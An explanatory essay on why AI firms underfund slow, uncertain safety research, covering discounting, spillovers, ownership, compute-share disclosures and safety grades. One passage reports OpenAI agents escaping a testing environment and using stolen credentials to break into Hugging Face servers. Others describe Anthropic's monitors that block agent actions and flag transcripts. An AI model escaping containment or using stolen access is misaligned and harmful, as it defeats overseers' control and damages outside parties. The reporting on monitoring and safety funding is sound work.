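# How competition and shareholder expectations shape AI firms' spending on slow, uncertain research

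## What makes slow research hard for a company to fund?

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies divide their money, computing power and staff among many kinds of research. Some of it goes into a product within months. Other research takes a decade, mostly benefits people outside the company, or fails. How much slow, uncertain research a company takes on depends on whether it can keep the returns, what its rivals do and what its owners expect.

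Long-horizon research, such as basic science, has an uncertain payoff that is years away. In AI, the example that worries people most is safety research, which aims to make AI systems less likely to cause harm, but only some of it is long-horizon. Within weeks, a firm can add a filter that stops its chatbot from explaining how to make a nerve agent, and it benefits right away from fewer scandals and easier sales to hospitals or banks. Other safety research tries to keep control of systems more capable than the people who built them, or to predict what a model will do from the billions of numbers inside it. Nobody knows when that work will succeed, or whether it will. If it does, much of the benefit may be a disaster that never happens, which the firm can't record as revenue.

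Most capability research, meaning work to make AI systems able to do more, runs on a short cycle in which a firm trains a bigger model, tunes it for programming or office work, and sells access. But a search for a wholly new way for machines to learn can take as long as any safety research, with an equally low chance of success. If impatience were a firm's only reason for cutting long-horizon safety research, it should cut basic capability research too. If it cuts the safety work but keeps the basic capability research, impatience is a poor explanation, and it makes more sense to ask who collects the returns.

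Slow research requires chips as well as money for salaries. A frontier lab (a firm, or a unit of one, that trains the most capable AI models) has a limited number of chips, and while they run a speculative experiment, they can't serve customers or train the next model.

### Discounting, with one example

A dollar next year is worth less to a firm than a dollar today, because the firm can invest today's dollar for the year. Firms account for this by discounting future money at a yearly rate, called the discount rate. At a rate of 10%, $110 next year is worth $100 today, and so is $121 in two years. In general, the firm divides a sum due in n years by (1 + r)^n, where r is the discount rate.

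Suppose a project costs $60 million now and has a 50% chance of paying $400 million in ten years; otherwise it pays nothing. The average payoff is $200 million. Discounting that at 10% a year means dividing by 1.1 ten times, or by about 2.59, which leaves about $77 million in today's money. After subtracting the cost, the project is worth about $17 million, so a firm that decides by this calculation should fund it.

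Small changes are enough to reverse that answer:

| Conditions | Average payoff in today's money | After the $60m cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% rate, firm keeps the whole payoff | $77m | +$17m |
| 15% rate, firm keeps the whole payoff | $49m | −$11m |
| 10% rate, half the payoff goes to rivals | $39m | −$21m |
| 10% rate, one chance in four that a rival finishes first and takes everything | $58m | −$2m |

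The science is equally promising in all four rows, but the firm's situation differs. Each of the three losing rows corresponds to a different pressure on slow research.

One reason slow research is hard to fund is that others capture some of the returns. Researchers publish, change jobs and talk, and competitors study each other's products. In this example, the firm must keep about 78% of the payoff to break even at a 10% rate, so losing just under a quarter of it would make the project unprofitable at that rate.

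Another difficulty is that rivals may finish first. The last row assumes that whoever finishes second gets nothing, but in many markets the second firm still earns something. Rivalry can also increase spending, since a firm that fears losing may put more money into the project that would keep it ahead. Whether rivalry raises or lowers spending depends on the research.

In the table, the higher discount rate represents owners who want results sooner. The project breaks even at a rate just under 13%. Raising the rate reduces the value of slow projects most. Moving from 10% to 15% cuts the present value of a payoff three years away by an eighth, but cuts that of the same payoff ten years away by more than a third. A quarterly sales target or a bonus that depends on this year's share price can have the same effect, even if owners never name a rate.

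Short-termism means giving up long-run value to improve results or share prices now. If a firm's owners could earn 15% elsewhere at the same risk, then using a 15% discount rate and turning the project down is the right decision for them. It is short-termism only if managers or shareholders discount the future by more than their alternatives justify, which is much harder to establish than the fact that a firm dropped a slow project.

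The example leaves out the chance to stop early, which can make a project worth much more. Suppose the firm could spend $10 million now on a two-year test that shows for certain whether the idea works, and pay the other $50 million only after a success. The project would then be worth about $46 million at a 10% rate and about $20 million even at 15%, because half the time the firm would stop after spending only $10 million. Research managers like to work in stages for this reason. It is doubtful how much this helps safety research, because a method for controlling machines that nobody has yet built may have no decisive test until somebody builds them.

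The 50% chance of success is also uncertain. A firm can estimate the odds for a factory or an oil well from past cases, but for long-horizon research the figure is closer to a guess. If the chance is 30% instead, the project loses $14 million at the 10% discount rate, so two honest managers can disagree about whether to fund the same proposal.

### Who the owners are

Whose patience counts depends on who owns the lab, and 2026 changed that for several of them.

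Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, and the AI labs of Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, are units of listed companies. Investors can buy shares in Meta or in Google's parent, Alphabet, but not in the labs alone, and advertising covers many of the costs. Elon Musk's AI firm xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, now also belongs to a listed company. Musk's rocket company SpaceX acquired it early in 2026 and listed on the Nasdaq exchange in June after raising some $75 billion, Ruwitch (2026) reported in *It's SpaceX's first day on the stock market*. It is unclear whether, or how much, such shareholders judge the lab itself. In February, Axios' *AI arms race approaches IPO reckoning* (2026) described SpaceX's future investors as buyers of a space company with an AI business, rather than the reverse.

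OpenAI and Anthropic both began with private money and unusual rules, but Anthropic has since become a listed company, on 19 November 2026. Each is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of those it affects. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also has a trust and separate share classes meant to protect its purpose. Its initial public offering (IPO, a company's first sale of shares to the general public) raised $81.3 billion, the most in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The headline of AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company* (2026) gives its valuation. Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that the company set aside up to a fifth of the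 shares on offer for small investors.

Buyers in Anthropic's offering paid $83 a share. CBS News reported that on the first day, trading opened at $111.50, reached $114.99 and fell back to about $95 by mid-afternoon. The company's prospects presumably changed little in those hours. When most of a company's value lies in profits that are years away, modest disagreements about the size of those profits, or the rate at which to discount them, lead to large disagreements about today's price.

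OpenAI, maker of ChatGPT, is still private, and a nonprofit technically controls it (O'Brien 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). When it filed preliminary papers with the US markets regulator in June, OpenAI said a listing might be some way off because some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company". In a September interview, its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a 2026 listing, citing safety and calling it "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Estrada 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). By early November, its president, Greg Brockman, expected the company to be ready in 2027 (Kitson 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

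Safety may not be the only reason for that delay. On 1 December, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) put the listing in the first half of 2027 and reported that OpenAI had cut its current private fundraising from $30 billion to at most $20 billion, after investors showed less interest than it had hoped. The outlet names no source. If the report is right, prospective investors were already disputing how much OpenAI's future was worth before its shares were listed on an exchange.

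Moonshot AI, the Chinese lab that makes the Kimi models, may also take on public shareholders. The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* relayed a Chinese press report that the company has filed confidentially to list in Hong Kong. Euronews' *Moonshot AI eyes Hong Kong IPO in early 2027* (2026) reported that it is aiming for early 2027, after reaching a valuation of $50 billion.

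DeepSeek has taken outside money on very different terms. From its founding in 2023, it relied on the profits of its parent, the investment firm High-Flyer. In June 2026 it closed its first outside round, worth more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion). The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 described the conditions in *DeepSeek首次融资落地*. Investors had to put their money into a partnership that the founder, Liang Wenfeng, manages. They got no votes and may not sell for five years, which screened out anyone looking for a quick exit. The one exception was a state AI fund, which got votes and no lock-up. According to Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, Liang also repeatedly told investors that the goal remained artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine with the full range of human abilities. In the terms of the example above,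 Liang was selecting owners with a low discount rate. Even so, a ten-year project would outlast the lock-up by five years.

A lab would turn to public shareholders, who might be impatient, mostly because its work costs so much. Axios described a contest so expensive and competitive that even its strongest players were being pushed towards public markets. O'Brien recounted that Altman had earlier called a listing OpenAI's "most likely path", given its need for capital. A lab that must match its competitors' spending needs more money than a few patient backers can supply, and raising that money brings in new owners, so pressure from rivals and pressure from owners are hard to separate.

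### Terms for describing rivalry

A spillover is a benefit of one firm's research that goes to others who did not pay for it. In the row of the table where half the payoff goes to rivals, the sponsor loses $21 million on the project, though it is worth $17 million to all the firms together. A sensible firm turns it down, so the industry misses out on that value.

A situation is zero-sum when one firm's gain equals its rivals' loss, as when two labs bid for a single contract of fixed value. It is positive-sum when all the firms can gain together, as when customers come to trust AI products in general and buy more from everyone. The AI business has features of both. Axios noted that rival firms had long been one another's customers, suppliers and partners, and that they were increasingly competing directly even though their funding still depended on each other's survival.

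A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. All the players may prefer another outcome but be unable to reach it by acting separately.

The $60 million project shows how that can happen. Suppose two firms can each fund one such project at a 10% rate, and half of each project's payoff goes to the other firm. If both fund, each collects $77 million, half from its own project and half from the other's, and comes out $17 million ahead. If only one funds, it loses $21 million while the other gains $39 million without spending anything. Each firm therefore does better by not funding, whether the other funds (it gains $39 million instead of $17 million) or doesn't (it avoids a $21 million loss). Neither firm funds and neither gains anything, which is the only Nash equilibrium here. This result depends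 on how much of the payoff goes to the other firm. If each firm kept four-fifths of its own payoff, funding would be the better choice whatever the other did.

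## How much do AI firms spend on safety and other slow research?

Figures for safety spending are scarce, and those that exist measure different things. Anthropic has published the share of its research computing power that went to safety in one week of July 2026. A columnist has roughly estimated how many people work on safety, and a nonprofit grades AI companies on safety. None of these figures separates long-term safety research, such as work on controlling machines more capable than people, from short-term work, such as building a chatbot filter.

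### Anthropic's accounts

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file its accounts with the Securities and Exchange Commission, usually on Form S-1. US accounting rules require a company to disclose its total research and development cost, but not how much of it went to safety and how much to capability.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes the company's legal structure as "consistent with our commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility". The company's spending is harder to connect to that commitment. Computing and infrastructure cost it $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.3 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That was more than half of its operating costs, which were about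 $17 billion, based on revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $0.7 billion. An amended filing showed operating expenses of $17.5 billion in the third quarter, up from $10.6 billion in the second (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

Neither account of the filing gives a figure for research, let alone safety research, and the totals are a poor guide to either. Firms use the same kinds of chips to train new models, run experiments and answer customers' questions, so spending on chips doesn't show how much went to research. The third-quarter total also includes $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity.

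Companies write an S-1 for investors, which affects how they present their safety work. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading for an AI newsletter, that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and trying to sound like a normal company. This is one commentator's judgement of tone, and a company could write cautiously for investors while spending as much on safety as before.

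### The share of computing power

Anthropic gave a more direct figure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, estimating that safety work took about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reported. Anthropic released the measurements on 17 September, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the leading labs to slow down together.

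Computing power is easier to verify than money or staff. Anthropic called it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Outsiders can in principle count chips and check what they are running, while a company can easily change a job title or a budget heading. Still, the 6% is the company's own estimate.

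One week is also a short sample, because large training runs start and stop. If half of the other research chips fell idle after a training run ended, the safety share would rise from 6% to about 11% even though the amount of safety work hadn't changed.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports Anthropic's caveat that safety research usually needs far less computing power than training a frontier model, so a share of computing power does not directly measure a company's whole effort on safety. Researchers can spend months studying a single finished model on a modest number of chips. The point is fair, but it also favors Anthropic, whose share is 6%.

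Other figures from the same release illustrate how much a share of work can differ from a share of computing power. By Anthropic's measure, its Claude models led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August. AI-driven research used about 12% of the research computing power in the July week. The two figures cover different months and may define AI-led work differently, so the gap is only suggestive.

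### What happens when the definition changes

Anthropic's estimate of 6% can become much smaller or larger under some simple assumptions, as the table below shows. Anthropic reported only the figure in the first row.

| Safety's share of ... | Share | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Research computing power | 6% | Anthropic's estimate for one week in July |
| All computing power | 3% | Research uses half of the company's computing power |
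| All operating costs | 1.6% | The 3% held for the first half of 2026, ignoring salaries |
| Research staff | 16% | A safety researcher uses a third as much computing power as a colleague |

Three percent of the first half's computing bill is about $270 million. Under these assumptions, Anthropic spends less than 2% of its costs on safety, while one in six of its researchers works on it. A critic could cite the share of costs and a defender the share of researchers, and both would be accurate.

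The table changes only the denominator, but the numerator is just as flexible, because people disagree about which work is safety work. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) illustrate the disclosure they want companies to make with a hypothetical company. Capability research uses 64% of its computing power, other research such as safety uses 4%, and another 4% runs safeguard classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. Safety is 4% of the total without the classifiers and 8% with them. The classifiers make the product safer, but they are a running cost, and a company could double the computing power they use without learning anything new about how to control a more capable model.

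Anthropic runs systems like this on its own AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision). One system checks actions before an agent takes them. IT之家 reported that Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August and found that this system had blocked about 0.002% of them. A second system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and the 50 or so most urgent go to a human reviewer. Counting the computing power these systems use as safety research would raise the total without adding any long-horizon research.

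Some research is both safety research and product research. A method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully reduces the risk that it does something nobody wanted, and makes it more useful to paying customers. Using a model to find security flaws likewise protects the public and shows buyers what the model can do. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) states that defenders used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software.

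Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, tried to separate capability research from other work. They want laws or voluntary commitments to limit the computing power that companies use to improve capabilities, so they have to assume that a company under such a limit will relabel its work. They would therefore rather count harmless work as capability research than let capability research pass as something else. They also treat work that needs little computing power as negligible. That makes sense for a limit on computing power, but it would be a bad way to measure safety research, much of which needs little computing power but a lot of people's time. A company reporting on its own research will tend to err in the other direction, by counting doubtful projects as safety.

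Outsiders can't settle such disputes while companies publish so little. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposed that companies regularly report how much computing power goes to AI research, to safety research and to customers, and that independent auditors verify the reports. The auditors would check that the chips they can see are used as the company claims, and would look for chips the company has hidden. Finding hidden chips is harder, but without that check a company could overstate safety's share of its computing power by leaving out chips used for other work.

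### Counting people

In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) wrote in March that the people working to make AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight. Such a flight carries perhaps 200 to 400 passengers. From what she called a rough estimate of staffing, she concluded that investment in safety jobs looked like "a rounding error" beside the money going into more powerful systems.

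That comparison is between a number of people and a sum of money, most of which buys chips. If 300 safety researchers each cost $1 million a year, a figure used only for illustration, they would cost $300 million in total. Anthropic was spending on computing at a rate of almost $18 billion a year in the first half of 2026, so the researchers' pay would be less than 2% of one company's computing bill. The ratio would be tiny even if half of all AI researchers worked on safety, because the whole industry spends far more on computing than on salaries. Olson's estimate of a few hundred people is more informative. If it is about right, very few people are working on a problem that several of these companies call one of the most important in the world.

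It is also hard to decide whom to include in a headcount. An engineer who trains a model to refuse requests for help making weapons may work on a product team without "safety" in their job title, while someone with "safety" in the title may spend their time deleting spam accounts. A company can therefore seem to have cut safety researchers when it has only moved them into product teams, or to have hired more when it has only renamed a moderation team.

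Employee counts are also becoming a worse measure of research effort. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development work in February 2026 and about 26% six months later. If software is doing a growing share of the research, employee counts capture less of the effort on both safety and capabilities.

Counting safety papers by company would avoid relying on job titles, but one paper may report a weekend's experiment and another may report three years of work. Companies also leave some research unpublished, which a count would miss.

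### Grades instead of budgets

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rates nine companies, more than any source above, on 37 indicators grouped into six subjects such as risk assessment, current harms and governance. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven experts then graded each company on each subject, choosing their own weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades. It keeps the individual experts' grades confidential.

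| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score (of 4.3) | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | not rated | F | 0.33 | F |

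Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are Chinese, and Mistral is French. The last column shows companies' grades for preventing catastrophes from highly advanced AI, the closest the index comes to measuring long-horizon safety research. Only two of its four indicators cover research: a company's own technical safety research and its support for safety research elsewhere. The other two cover its strategy and how it monitors and controls its models in-house.

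Most of the other indicators concern conduct and openness. Ten of the 37 cover information sharing, and a company can improve its score on these by publishing the standing instructions it gives its models or by answering the institute's own survey. These steps may matter a good deal for safety, but they cost almost nothing compared with a research programme. The grades are therefore an unreliable guide to research funding, since a firm that did excellent safety research in secret would get a poor grade, and a good whistleblowing policy would raise a firm's grade even if it had no laboratory.

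Small changes in the grades are not very informative. The index uses the American scale, on which a C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI just missed one with 2.28. The institute has also added two indicators since the previous edition, one on major safety incidents and one on military use, so a company's grade could fall even if its research didn't change. Large gaps are more informative because they don't depend on how the indicators are weighted. For example, the panel found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

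The companies' ranking doesn't match their owners' patience in any simple way. DeepSeek received a failing grade, even though its founder chose investors who would wait at least five years and who mostly have no vote. Meta, a listed company whose shareholders can sell on any trading day, moved up from sixth place to fourth. Nine companies are too few to prove anything, and the grades don't measure spending, but they are evidence against the idea that patient owners are enough to produce a strong safety programme.

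### OpenAI's teams and promises

OpenAI has the longest public record of creating and closing safety teams. In July 2023 it announced a Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team aimed to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over the four years.

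The promise was smaller than it sounds because it was based on the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, so the team's share would shrink as the company bought more chips. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, 20% of the 2023 total would be 10% of the total in 2024, 5% in 2025 and 2.5% in 2026. OpenAI also did not specify how much the team would get in any one year, so an outsider could not have known that it was breaking the promise until late in the period.

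The team did not last that long. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to the promised computing power and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. Leike, who went to Anthropic, wrote at the time that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" at OpenAI. *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem* (Goldman, 2026) quoted this remark as a sign of how competition had changed the company's priorities.

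Leike's account fits that reading, since a lab that needs chips for its next product has fewer to spare for a four-year project. But Leike was himself involved in the dispute over resources. The team also lost both its leaders at once, some months after Sutskever joined the board's failed attempt to remove Altman, and their departures could have ended the team even if OpenAI had no rivals. Stock market pressure can't have been the direct cause, because OpenAI had no publicly traded shares.

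In February 2026, OpenAI reportedly closed another group, Mission Alignment, and reassigned its few members. In AI research, "alignment" usually means getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend, but this group mainly explained the company's mission to employees and the public. Closing it may have weakened an internal voice for caution, but it probably removed little or no technical research, so it isn't comparable to the closure of Superalignment.

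In a dispute in October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked directly on safety, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. The company said that an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but it gave few details. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company's response to the three also included an internal memo.

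The three researchers give a different account of their dismissals. In July, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Korbak wrote that OpenAI said it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR, though talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with people at other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring and, according to the researchers' letter, had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

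Both accounts could be partly true. Someone can break a rule on confidential information while doing honest safety work, and a company can enforce that rule more strictly against people who make trouble for it. Three dismissals barely change OpenAI's spending on safety. The larger effect, which wouldn't show up in spending figures, may be on the people who stayed. The three wrote that they feared what OpenAI had said about their dismissals had already made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety.

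### Growth, and where it might come from

Over the same period, some safety work grew. The Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first in risk assessment for its broader set of tests and its work with outside testers. It credited Anthropic with solid tests of whether its models can do AI research on their own or scheme against their users. Meta now pays outsiders who find flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe, and Alibaba Cloud disclosed more than its peers about how often its models misbehave. According to the panel, Z.ai builds some safety research into its products.

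Much of this is testing, which is useful quickly because a lab needs the results before it releases a model. Labs also need more tests as their models learn to do more, so the number of tests can rise while safety work as a whole falls behind. Some reviewers on the institute's panel had related doubts about two approaches that labs favour, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and reading the reasoning that a model writes down before it answers, because "detection is not prevention". These methods might show a lab that its model is plotting, but the lab would still need a way to build one that doesn't.

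The new work has several possible causes. Legal deadlines were approaching in the United States and the European Union, and the institute noted that five companies published or updated fuller safety frameworks during that time. Customers may want test results before they trust a model with their files. An embarrassing incident such as the Hugging Face break-in can lead a company to fund work that arguments alone would not have persuaded it to fund. Richer companies can also afford more of everything, including safety. Anthropic's measure covers a single week, so it can't show a trend. To separate the causes, an outsider would need the same measure from several labs over several years, along with the dates on which their rivals, owners and legal duties changed.

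Lack of cash probably doesn't limit safety research at Anthropic. Nolan reported that the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Chips were scarcer, and Anthropic told investors that computing power on short-term contracts "currently costs significantly more" than power from its multi-year deals. It blamed its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million mainly on the short-term contracts. Such prices make it more expensive for a lab to give chips to its safety team.

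When Anthropic published its measurements, it wrote that it would expect the numbers to shift if labs coordinated on slowing down. That implies that rivals affect how it divides its computing power today. The admission is useful, but it is also convenient for Anthropic because it moves part of the responsibility for the 6% onto other companies.

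## Which research pays back the firm that does it?

Because of spillovers, a firm that pays for research usually keeps only part of the benefit. Economists call the firm's gain from its spending the private return, and the gain to everyone, including the firm, the social return.

The gap between private and social returns can be wide even for finished products. In 1977 the economist Edwin Mansfield and colleagues estimated that 17 industrial innovations had a median private return of 25% a year and a median social return of 56%. Firms can patent products and keep manufacturing methods secret, but basic research is usually published in journals, so the firm's share of the benefit is probably smaller still. That share is hard to measure because much of the benefit turns up decades later in other people's inventions.

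### Why knowledge is hard to charge for

In a 1959 paper on the economics of basic research, Richard Nelson pointed out that a discovery is often most useful in an industry where its sponsor doesn't do business. A chemical company may learn something that helps only drug makers. Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) explains why knowledge is hard to sell. A buyer wants to know what an idea is before paying for it, but once the seller has explained it, the buyer has it for free. A patent gets around this by letting the owner charge for use. But letting one more firm use an existing idea costs almost nothing, so a patent pays for research by keeping out some people who could have used the result.

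In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) still agreed with most of the 1959 paper, but thought that both early papers had treated uncertainty too neatly, as if a firm could put odds on each outcome. Researchers often can't imagine the path their work will take. At Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, William Shockley's team built an amplifier that worked, but not in the way they had predicted. Working out why led Shockley to new theory and a Nobel Prize.

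Nelson also argued in his 1959 paper that universities and public laboratories are generally better places for basic research, because they are more used to making their findings public. Research on frontier AI models is harder to do there, because it may need thousands of chips and access to models that a company hasn't released.

### Large companies' retreat from science

Companies have nonetheless done a great deal of science. *Killing the Golden Goose?* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2015) found that listed American companies cut back between 1980 and 2007. Their scientists published fewer journal articles in a range of industries, with biotechnology the main exception, while the companies took out more patents. A company's published science also came to add less to its share price and to the price a buyer would pay for the whole company, but patents kept their value. Large companies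 still wanted inventions based on science, but they relied more on start-ups and universities to supply them.

Arora and colleagues doubted that companies were publishing fewer articles just because they had become more secretive. A secretive company should hold back applied papers first, since these are closest to products, but the decline was especially large in basic and high-impact journals. Secrecy also wouldn't explain why buyers stopped paying as much for companies with scientific skill. Science hadn't become less useful either, since patents kept citing it at the same rate.

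They found two more likely causes. Companies in industries with more competition from Chinese imports did less science and were more inclined to patent. Companies that narrowed their range of business also published less, and the difference in publications between those that narrowed most and those that narrowed least equaled 87% of the average company's publications. Nelson had suggested in 1959 that a company with many lines of business is more likely to be able to use whatever its scientists find. Both findings are correlations, however, and a company in trouble may sell divisions and close laboratories at the same time.

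In 2015 the same economists saw no evidence that firms were finding it harder to keep the benefits of their research, but new data later changed that conclusion. In *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research* (2020, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2021), Arora, Belenzon and Sheer traced who had used each company's science. They matched 800,000 scientific papers and 1.3 million patents to 3,807 listed American manufacturers between 1980 and 2015. Patents cite earlier work, including scientific papers, so the economists treated citations in a company's own patents to its papers as a sign that it had used its research. They counted citations in rivals' patents as spillovers, giving more weight to rivals whose sales overlapped more with the company's.

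A company later published more papers when its own patents had cited its earlier ones, and fewer when its rivals' patents had. In the manuscript's preferred estimate, 10% more citations from rivals' patents were associated with about 1.5% fewer papers. About 0.64 of a citation from the company's own patents offset one from a rival's. A company can therefore tolerate rivals using much of its research, provided it also uses the research itself.

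When a field becomes promising, a company publishes more in it and rivals cite those papers more, which would hide any discouraging effect of spillovers in this comparison. To get around this, the economists used differences in tax credits for research, which lead some rivals to patent more for reasons unrelated to how promising the science is. The estimated effect of rivals' citations then nearly doubled, but the economists don't claim to have proved cause and effect.

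Over the whole period, rivals' patents became about 350% more likely to cite a company's science, while the company's own patents became only 150% more likely to do so. Applying their estimates to those trends, the economists calculated that the shift could account for at most 40% of the fall in corporate publications. Publications fell least in the life sciences, where patents protect inventions best, as one would expect if leakage to rivals matters.

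### Bell Labs

AT&T's Bell Labs is the usual example of what a company will fund when competitors can't use its discoveries to take its customers. AT&T ran most of the American telephone system as a regulated monopoly until the government broke it up in 1984. Bell Labs invented the transistor in 1947, and AT&T licensed it widely. Texas Instruments and the company that became Sony built businesses on it, but neither could take AT&T's telephone subscribers. AT&T could also use better electronics in its own enormous network, and regulators let it recover research costs through telephone bills.

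Most monopolies have produced nothing like Bell Labs, so monopoly alone doesn't explain it. Arrow showed that a monopolist can have less reason to invent than a newcomer, because part of the profit from a new product replaces profit the monopolist was already making. AT&T also had a political reason to share its research. The government repeatedly threatened it with antitrust action, and a 1956 settlement made it license its existing patents for free. A famous laboratory that shared its results helped AT&T argue that its monopoly served the public.

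After the break-up, AT&T faced more competition, and in 1996 it placed Bell Labs in a separate company, Lucent. Xerox had always been less protected from competition. Its Palo Alto laboratory developed the graphical screen of windows and icons, which Xerox had little use for but Apple and Microsoft turned into huge businesses. The laboratory also produced the laser printer, which let Xerox recoup its investment because it was close to the company's main business of copying, as Arora and colleagues note.

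Rivals also build on discoveries faster than they used to. Arora and colleagues quote Andrew Odlyzko, a former Bell Labs researcher, who compared photocopying with high-temperature superconductivity. Chester Carlson invented photocopying in 1937, and so few others were interested that Xerox could still patent a range of related techniques when it brought the technology to market around 1950. After IBM researchers in Zurich announced high-temperature superconductivity in the 1980s, other groups made important further discoveries within weeks.

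### What AI labs publish

In June 2017, eight Google researchers published a paper on the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's large language models. OpenAI built its first GPT model on the design within a year. Google patented the transformer in the US in 2019, but rivals still used it. By 2023 all eight researchers had left Google, most to start companies, although one later returned.

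Google also gained a lot from the transformer, in translation, search and later its Gemini models. But OpenAI used Google's published idea to build ChatGPT, which threatened Google's search business after its release in November 2022. This kind of spillover was associated with less research among the manufacturers.

Google responded by publishing less freely. In February 2023 its research chief, Jeff Dean, told staff that the company would share papers only after turning the work into products, according to *The Washington Post*. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. One former researcher said that being unable to publish would kill a scientist's career. If many scientists agree, secrecy makes them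 more expensive to hire.

A publication limit lets a firm keep more of the return on its research without doing any less of it. Google DeepMind's embargo covered papers with commercial value. Arora and colleagues would expect that pattern if firms were keeping research secret, but they didn't find it in the older data. A drop in papers from AI labs is therefore weak evidence that the labs are doing less slow research, and better evidence that outsiders can build on less of it.

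The limits may also affect safety research, although the evidence is disputed. A former employee told the *Financial Times* that Google DeepMind had blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because it might look like an attack on a competitor. A person close to the lab replied that it does not block papers on security flaws and routinely publishes them.

At Meta, basic research itself seems to have become a lower priority. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, founded the company's basic-research lab, FAIR, in 2013, and for years it published freely. In 2025 Meta put FAIR in a new division for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. That October, Meta cut about 600 jobs in the division, including some at FAIR, but spared the new team building its most advanced models. The next month, LeCun announced that he was leaving to start a company for long-term research.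 One possible reason for the change is that rivals were benefiting from Meta's research. Another is that Meta's Llama 4 models had disappointed users that spring. A company that has fallen behind may want its scientists working on the next model, whether or not rivals are copying their research.

Yet some investors will fund years of research before a company has anything to sell. Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI, and said that its first product would be a safe superintelligence. By April 2025 it had raised about $3 billion, at a valuation of $32 billion, without releasing anything. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, raised $2 billion that year before it had a product.

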